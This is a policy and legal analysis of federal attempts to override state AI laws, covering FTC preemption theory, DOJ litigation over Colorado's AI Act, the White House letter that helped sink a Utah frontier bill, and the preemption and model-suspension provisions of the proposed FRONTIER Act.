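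The FTC has a better claim to authority, since it can act against deceptive practices in most industries. It voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on its theory (FTC, 2026), which assumes that consumers expect AI systems to be accurate and objective. On this theory, a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers its system's answers towards an ideological goal. If a state law forces the company to do this, the FTC argues, the law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

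Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes the proposed statement as guidance rather than a rule. Courts don't have to follow an agency's opinion about preemption. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Food and Drug Administration had declared in the introduction to a rule that its approval of a drug label overrode state lawsuits. The Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and upheld the damages awarded to a patient who had lost her arm after an injection. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, told the FTC that the agency has no power to preempt state law at all.

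The claimed conflict is also doubtful. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the FTC objects to *undisclosed* objectives. A company could obey both the state and the FTC by telling users that it adjusts some answers to comply with state law. Miller and Whitford's *US FTC proposal to preempt state AI laws raises First Amendment concerns* (2026) reports that even some supporters of preemption worry about free speech or think the proposal may not work.

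The FTC could write a binding rule instead, but it would have to show that the deceptive practice is widespread and hold public hearings, which usually takes years. No version of this theory would have much effect on the frontier laws, because none of them dictates a model's answers, and the accurate information they require developers to publish is hard to call deceptive.

The statement's main example was a Colorado law that the state had already repealed when the FTC proposed the statement (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

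### Can the Justice Department sue a state?

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in a memorandum of January 9, 2026. Its "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws inconsistent with the President's policy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

A state law isn't illegal just because it conflicts with the President's policy, so the task force needs another legal ground. The federal government can sue when a state law conflicts with a federal statute, as it did over Arizona's immigration law in 2010. But Congress has passed no statute on frontier models that a state law could conflict with. The order therefore suggests suing over interstate commerce, among other grounds.

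The Yale Journal on Regulation's article on the leaked draft argues that courts should refuse to hear many such cases from the Justice Department. Private companies normally bring them, because they are the ones losing money. If the department could bring them too, the President would gain power over interstate commerce at Congress's expense. The department could cite *In re Debs* (1895), in which the Supreme Court let the government get an injunction against a railway strike that was blocking trade and the mail. That case concerned strikers, though, not a state statute.

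The easier course is to join a lawsuit that a company has already started, and the department did this in Colorado.

### What did the court order in Colorado?

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, addressed discrimination, not catastrophic risk. It required companies that build or use "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about things like jobs, loans, housing and health care. Violations could cost up to $20,000 each, according to *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026).

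xAI sued on April 9, 2026, on four constitutional grounds:

- **Free speech:** the act would make it change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to match the state's views.
- **Interstate commerce:** the act covered systems built elsewhere if they affected even one Colorado resident, and xAI had no office in the state.
- **Due process:** key terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" were too vague.
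- **Equal protection:** the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) calls this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order. The department argued only that the act violated equal protection. According to the National Law Review (2026), its two counts were that the act pushed companies to discriminate in order to even out their statistics, and that the act's diversity exemption openly allowed discrimination.

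The department chose an equal protection argument partly for procedural reasons. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases about things like race and sex if the attorney general certifies that they are important, so the judge had to let the department in. The department would not have the same right in a challenge to SB 53, because a law about safety frameworks doesn't sort people by race or sex.

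Jung calls what followed the task force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement". The court's own records don't support this. On April 27 the magistrate judge, Chung (2026), in his *Minute Order*, granted a motion that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general had filed together. The order has two main parts:

1. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or in the 14 days after it. This also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session.
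2. xAI does not have to make that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules.

Chung gave practical reasons, such as saving the parties money, and did not address whether the act was constitutional. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), updated on November 16, shows no request for an injunction and no ruling on the claims. The only activity after April was a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

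So the court approved a truce, which protects xAI from enforcement about as well as an injunction would for as long as it lasts. But the truce sets no precedent that a developer could use against another state.

Colorado's legislature repealed the act without a court order. It had already postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026, at a special session in August 2025, four months before Trump's order. A working group convened by Governor Jared Polis published a proposed rewrite on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Attorney General Phil Weiser, who was defending the act, as "already skeptical" of it. Polis signed the replacement on May 14. It relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

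The lawsuit may have hurried the legislators, and the order's criticism of Colorado may have influenced the March draft. But Colorado had begun to retreat from its law before the lawsuit or the order, and the June deadline gave legislators a reason to finish even without federal pressure.

### The letter to Utah

Federal pressure probably made more difference in Utah, where the administration didn't go to court. Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 was a frontier AI bill much like SB 53 that required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also required a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors were likely to access.

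On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to Utah Senate Majority Leader Kirk Cullimore Jr. that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reports. About three weeks remained in the legislature's annual 45-day session, and the bill later died in the Senate.

The letter is a likely cause of HB 286's failure. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, and the letter went to the leader of the Senate, where the bill failed. But the letter's effect on each senator's decision is unknown, and the bill may have failed for other reasons.

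The word "unfixable" suggests that the White House preferred no bill to a narrower one. Trump's order says that his proposed federal law must leave state child safety protections alone, so the White House could have asked Fiefia to keep the chatbot plan and drop the rest. The letter needed no legal authority, only a Republican leadership that didn't want a fight with a Republican president, and Fiefia could not appeal against it to a judge.

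If the bill had passed, it would have done little to slow a developer that already complies with SB 53. Its failure may matter more as a signal to Republicans in other states who were considering stronger bills.

### No known federal suit against a frontier law

By early December 2026 the federal government was not known to have challenged SB 53, RAISE or SB 315 in court. Its other reported intervention on xAI's side concerned a Minnesota law against tools that "nudify" pictures of real people. The New Republic's *Trump's DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn People Nude* reports that in August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief from a government that isn't a party to the case, arguing that the law was too broad.

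The department has good reasons to avoid challenging the frontier laws in court. Several developers supported them, complying with them costs little, and there is no federal statute to enforce. A defeat would also give other states a favourable ruling to cite.

Challenging state laws may also have become a lower priority for the Justice Department. In October Todd Blanche, who had succeeded Bondi, merged the AI Litigation Task Force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* (2026). The old task force existed only to challenge state laws, while the new one mostly coordinates cases against foreign governments, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. It also controls the department's civil lawsuits about AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New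 Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so a suit against a state remains possible.

### Has deterrence worked better than litigation?

Deterrence has achieved more than litigation, mainly because litigation has achieved so little. A year after the order, the Justice Department had reached a truce in Colorado over a law that the state then repealed, but it had won no known ruling that a state AI law was invalid. By contrast, a single letter probably helped to kill a frontier bill in about three weeks.

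The full effect of the threats is impossible to measure, because nobody can count the bills legislators decided not to write. But the threats clearly failed in the states with frontier laws. Hochul signed RAISE the same month Trump signed his order. Illinois passed SB 315 the following year, and California added two more AI laws in September. These are Democratic states, where defying Trump carries very little political risk, and there are more such states after November's elections.

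A White House letter should work best in Republican states, but even there its effect is limited. Fiefia went on to win his primary easily. Republican attorneys general in Florida and several other states have sued OpenAI, and some of their demands would restrict development far more than HB 286 would have. The order gives the administration little to use against them because it targets state AI laws, while they rely on consumer protection and nuisance laws that are much older than AI.

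Congress could also make the order harder to carry out by withholding money. Six days after Trump signed it, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts introduced a bill to bar agencies from spending federal money on the order, and offered the same ban as an amendment to a spending package. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they could try to put the ban in a budget that Trump needs to sign.

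## What would a federal statute do to state frontier laws?

Congress could displace state laws directly, which Trump's order could not do. In 2025 Republicans proposed freezing state rules for ten years without imposing any duties on developers. The latest proposal would put strict federal duties on developers and let stricter state laws stand. Congress had passed neither proposal by early December 2026.

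| Proposal | What it would displace | What it would require of developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most state AI laws, for ten years | Nothing | Senate removed it, 99 to 1, on July 1, 2025 |
| White House framework, March 20, 2026 | State rules that differ from one national standard | A "minimally burdensome" standard | A request to Congress, not a bill |
| Great American AI Act, June 4 | State laws on how developers build models, for three years | Safety frameworks, six-monthly audits, incident reports | Sponsors split it into smaller bills |
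| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | State duties on developers in three areas, with no time limit | Frameworks, audits and incident reports, plus obedience to federal orders suspending a model | In committee |
| Trahan's rewrite, November 19 | Only state laws weaker than the federal one | The July duties, plus audits of recursive self-improvement | Full text not released |

### From a freeze to a bargain

House Republicans put the moratorium in Trump's 2025 budget bill. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but only if each provision concerns federal money, so senators turned the moratorium into a condition on broadband grants. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to drop it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition was somewhat weaker than that margin suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium,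 voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

The White House framework of March 2026 followed from Trump's December order, which told his advisers to draft a federal law. The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reports.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) offered the states' supporters more. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, writes that their 269-page draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but keep general laws and rules about models already in use. In return, large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months,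 with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both the override and these duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Most of the duties in those laws would continue. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft borrowed heavily from the state laws, and IAPP's *A view from DC* says it would dramatically expand the Illinois audit. Critics saw little difference between federalizing the laws and abolishing them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). They have a point about who controls the rules, since a state can't amend a federal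 law.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills so that each could go to the right committee. The rules for frontier developers became H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The federal duties are mostly stricter than the state ones. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas under SB 53 the developer largely decides how good its framework has to be. Every large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its framework. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside body to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions are adequate. That review would cover models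 the developer uses only in-house.

The bill would also cover some companies below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. A developer with as little as $50 million in revenue would count as large if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years, so a well-funded start-up could qualify.

This bill would give a developer 72 hours to report any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI could argue that SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, but it would have a much harder time making that argument under this bill.

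### What section 9(b) covers

In exchange, section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing anything that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- risk transparency, meaning disclosure of how a developer manages catastrophic risks, what its tests found, or how it trained a model, where that bears on such risks;
- third-party auditing, which includes any requirement to get outside certification, registration or approval before training or releasing a model, if it relates to catastrophic risk;
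- incident reporting to governments.

States could still enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. California's AB 2013 would probably survive, because the training data summaries it requires have little to do with catastrophe, although Trahan's office had listed it among the laws the June draft would displace. State protections for whistleblowers would probably survive as well, because an employee's report is not a disclosure by the developer.

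Section 9(b) of the July text has no time limit, so its ban on state rules would last until Congress changed it. That is worse for Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, than the three-year ban in the June draft, which he objected to in December. Broadband Breakfast notes that the July ban would block most of the Utah bill he plans to bring back next year, but probably not the child protection plan for chatbots.

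The bill doesn't define "new", so California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, since developers have had them since January 2026. A developer would answer that the clause also stops states from *enforcing* laws, which makes most sense if it covers existing laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) supports the developer's reading, because it names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A judge would probably agree with the developer, though some judges give little weight to what sponsors write about a bill.

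The bill's ban on state duties also has no start date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year before they owed a federal framework or audit. If Trump signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California could no longer make developers follow their own safety frameworks, and the federal duty to follow one would not begin until March 2028. Adding one sentence to the bill could close this gap. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but wants state laws to stay until their replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

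### Three state rules under each federal text

Suppose a state required companies to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and also banned them from training frontier models within its borders for six months. No state has passed such a ban.

| State rule | 2025 moratorium | Section 9(b) | Floor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Suspended for ten years | Void | Survives if stricter than the federal rule |
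| Annual audit | Suspended for ten years | Void | Survives if stricter than the federal rule |
| Six-month bar on training | Suspended for ten years | Probably survives | Probably survives |

The moratorium would have treated all three alike. (Under the Senate's version, a state could have kept them by giving up the broadband money.)

Section 9(b) would have the stranger result of voiding a duty to publish a document while leaving a ban on training in force. A ban on training falls outside the section's three areas because it doesn't require a developer to disclose anything, hire an auditor or report an incident. It isn't on the list of laws that states may keep, because it targets AI developers, but a law needs that protection only if section 9(b) covers it. The June draft would have overridden all three rules, since each regulates how developers build models.

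The ban would be safer in court without an exception for safe models. If the legislature let a developer resume training once an outside expert had approved its safeguards, that approval would count as third-party auditing, which section 9(b) would forbid the state to require. Florida has a similar problem, because it wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside approval. Florida could reply that it is suing under a general consumer law, which the bill exempts, but OpenAI would say that an order about how one AI company builds its models isn't general.

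Developers would also argue that the training bar conflicts with the rest of the act. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", under orders that expire unless the Secretary renews them. A state that stopped all training for six months without finding such a risk would arguably upset that scheme, much as the injured driver's claim against Honda upset the federal policy on airbags. The Supreme Court found a conflict in that case even though the statute expressly preserved some state claims.

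The state seems to have the better reading. Trahan's summary describes section 9 as matching preemption to "the governance functions the Act occupies", yet suspending development is one of those functions and Congress would have left it off the list. Section 8 is written as the exclusive means of restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, but only for federal officials, "including the President", and it doesn't mention the states. A judge who thought the result absurd could still avoid that reading.

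Even if the bar on training survived section 9(b), it would still face a commerce clause challenge if it reached training in other states, and most developers could easily avoid a bar that applied only within the state.

### Who decides whether a state law is stricter?

Trahan's November rewrite would change section 9(b) from a ceiling to a floor. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Nobody can say without the full text, but existing federal laws offer two models. Federal health privacy law lets stricter state rules stand, and the courts usually decide which ones are stricter. A 1999 banking law also keeps stricter state privacy rules, but leaves the decision to a federal agency.

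Whether the Commerce Department or the courts decided would matter most in the next two years. If the department decided, officials who answer to Trump would judge the laws he has been trying to remove. Courts would be slower and more independent, and might disagree with each other.

Someone also has to decide whether to compare whole laws or single duties. SB 53 usually allows 15 days to report an incident, against 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act, but it protects whistleblowers and the federal bill does not. A duty-by-duty comparison would remove California's deadline but keep its whistleblower rules, while a comparison of whole laws could remove both or keep both. The Illinois audit is so similar to the bill's own yearly audit that it might count as equal, not stricter.

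The training bar looks stricter than anything in the bill, but a stricter rule is not always "more protective." A developer could argue that a delayed model would have found security holes in hospital software, or that the delay helps a less careful rival. These are reasonable objections to a bad pause, and a court would find them hard to assess. A statute whose only test was whether the state demands more of developers would avoid this argument.

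### Who wants a ceiling, and who wants a floor?

State legislators have mostly opposed a ceiling. The 203 who signed the June letter warned that industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Section 9(b) is narrower than the provision they criticised, but the doubt about the word "new" shows they were right to expect litigation.

Governors have continued to sign state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in May 2026, although the technology trade group CCIA had asked him to veto it. California Governor Gavin Newsom might accept a strong federal law, since in 2024 he defended a California-only approach as a response to inaction in Congress.

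The industry wants uniform rules, which a floor can't guarantee. Hendrix reports that two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. Keith reports that CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, wants to define what an audit measures before anyone requires one, and suggests using international standards. He has a point, because the July bill's standard for adequacy reviews is whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and auditors have no accepted way to measure that. They can easily check whether a company keeps its promises.

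Safety groups disagree about how much to give up. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling, according to ArcaMax. The auditing institute considers the bill a step in the right direction, which makes sense for someone who cares most about outside checks. Carson's view makes more sense if you expect states to pass much stronger laws soon. His case is weakened because neither California nor New York has revived its ban on unsafe releases, but November's elections increased the number of states where he can hope for stronger laws.

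### Can either version pass?

In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If each party voted together, the two versions would need these extra votes:

| | Ceiling, with Republican support | Floor, with Democratic support |
|---|---|---|
| House majority (218) | 45 Democrats | None |
| Ending a Senate filibuster (60) | 16 Democrats | 4 Republicans |
| If the President vetoes it | A veto is unlikely | 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives |

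A federal floor could plausibly reach Trump's desk, but he would probably veto it, and overriding him would take a quarter of the Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports a new cross-party AI safety caucus in the House, but it has only about two dozen members, from both parties, so it can't supply enough Republican votes. A Democratic Speaker can block a federal ceiling by refusing to hold a vote.

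Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December, before his party lost control. Lau and colleagues summarise Politico's reporting that he had not agreed to Trahan's changes by December 1 and that she might go ahead without him. Must-pass bills remain another possible route, since a president who wants a budget or defence bill may accept a provision he dislikes in it.

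The parties are closer on the duties than on preemption. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also finds that both parties support mandatory safety frameworks, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. A deal might combine those duties with a ceiling on state rules that expires or covers only paperwork. Without a deal, the state laws stay in place, which suits the states better than the industry.

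### Could a federal law slow developers more?

A federal law could slow developers far more than the state laws it replaced, if officials chose to use it. None of the state frontier laws lets an official halt a dangerous model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend such a model's development, release or internal use nationwide.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and before it expired the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, so a suspension could run for 135 days before it needed renewal. That is three quarters of the cycle for a developer that trains a new model every 180 days. Courts generally couldn't review the order during the provisional stage. The order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. The developer therefore couldn't easily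 use a dangerous model to build its successor, but it could still train a different model from scratch.

Breaking the order carries a fine of up to $10 million a day. OpenAI could afford that, since its 2025 revenue was about $55 million a day, but anyone who wilfully broke the order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

But the Secretary would never have to issue an order, even after an outside reviewer referred an imminent catastrophic risk, which reviewers would have to do within 72 hours of finding one. An administration committed to acceleration would probably use the power rarely. The threshold is also high, because the bill defines a catastrophic risk by the same levels of death and damage as the state laws. The Hugging Face attack came nowhere near those levels, so to justify an order the Secretary would have had to argue that the next attack might reach them.

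The minimum standards for safety frameworks could cause delays more often. If the Commerce Department required particular safeguards before a model's release or internal use, a developer that didn't have them ready would have to wait, because it couldn't change the rule the way it can change its own framework. But the department could instead set standards that every large developer already meets.

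Section 8 might even make federal intervention harder. It would void any federal action outside its own procedure that limits a model mainly because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials who feared a catastrophe and wanted to repeat June's export controls on two Anthropic models would have to follow that procedure or give a different reason.

A federal floor would leave more ways to slow a developer, because a state could add a waiting period or a ban on unsafe releases if the federal government did not. Trahan's rewrite would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to Politico. Those audits could directly slow development if a developer had to finish one before letting a model help build the next model, but an audit that runs alongside the work would probably cause no delay.
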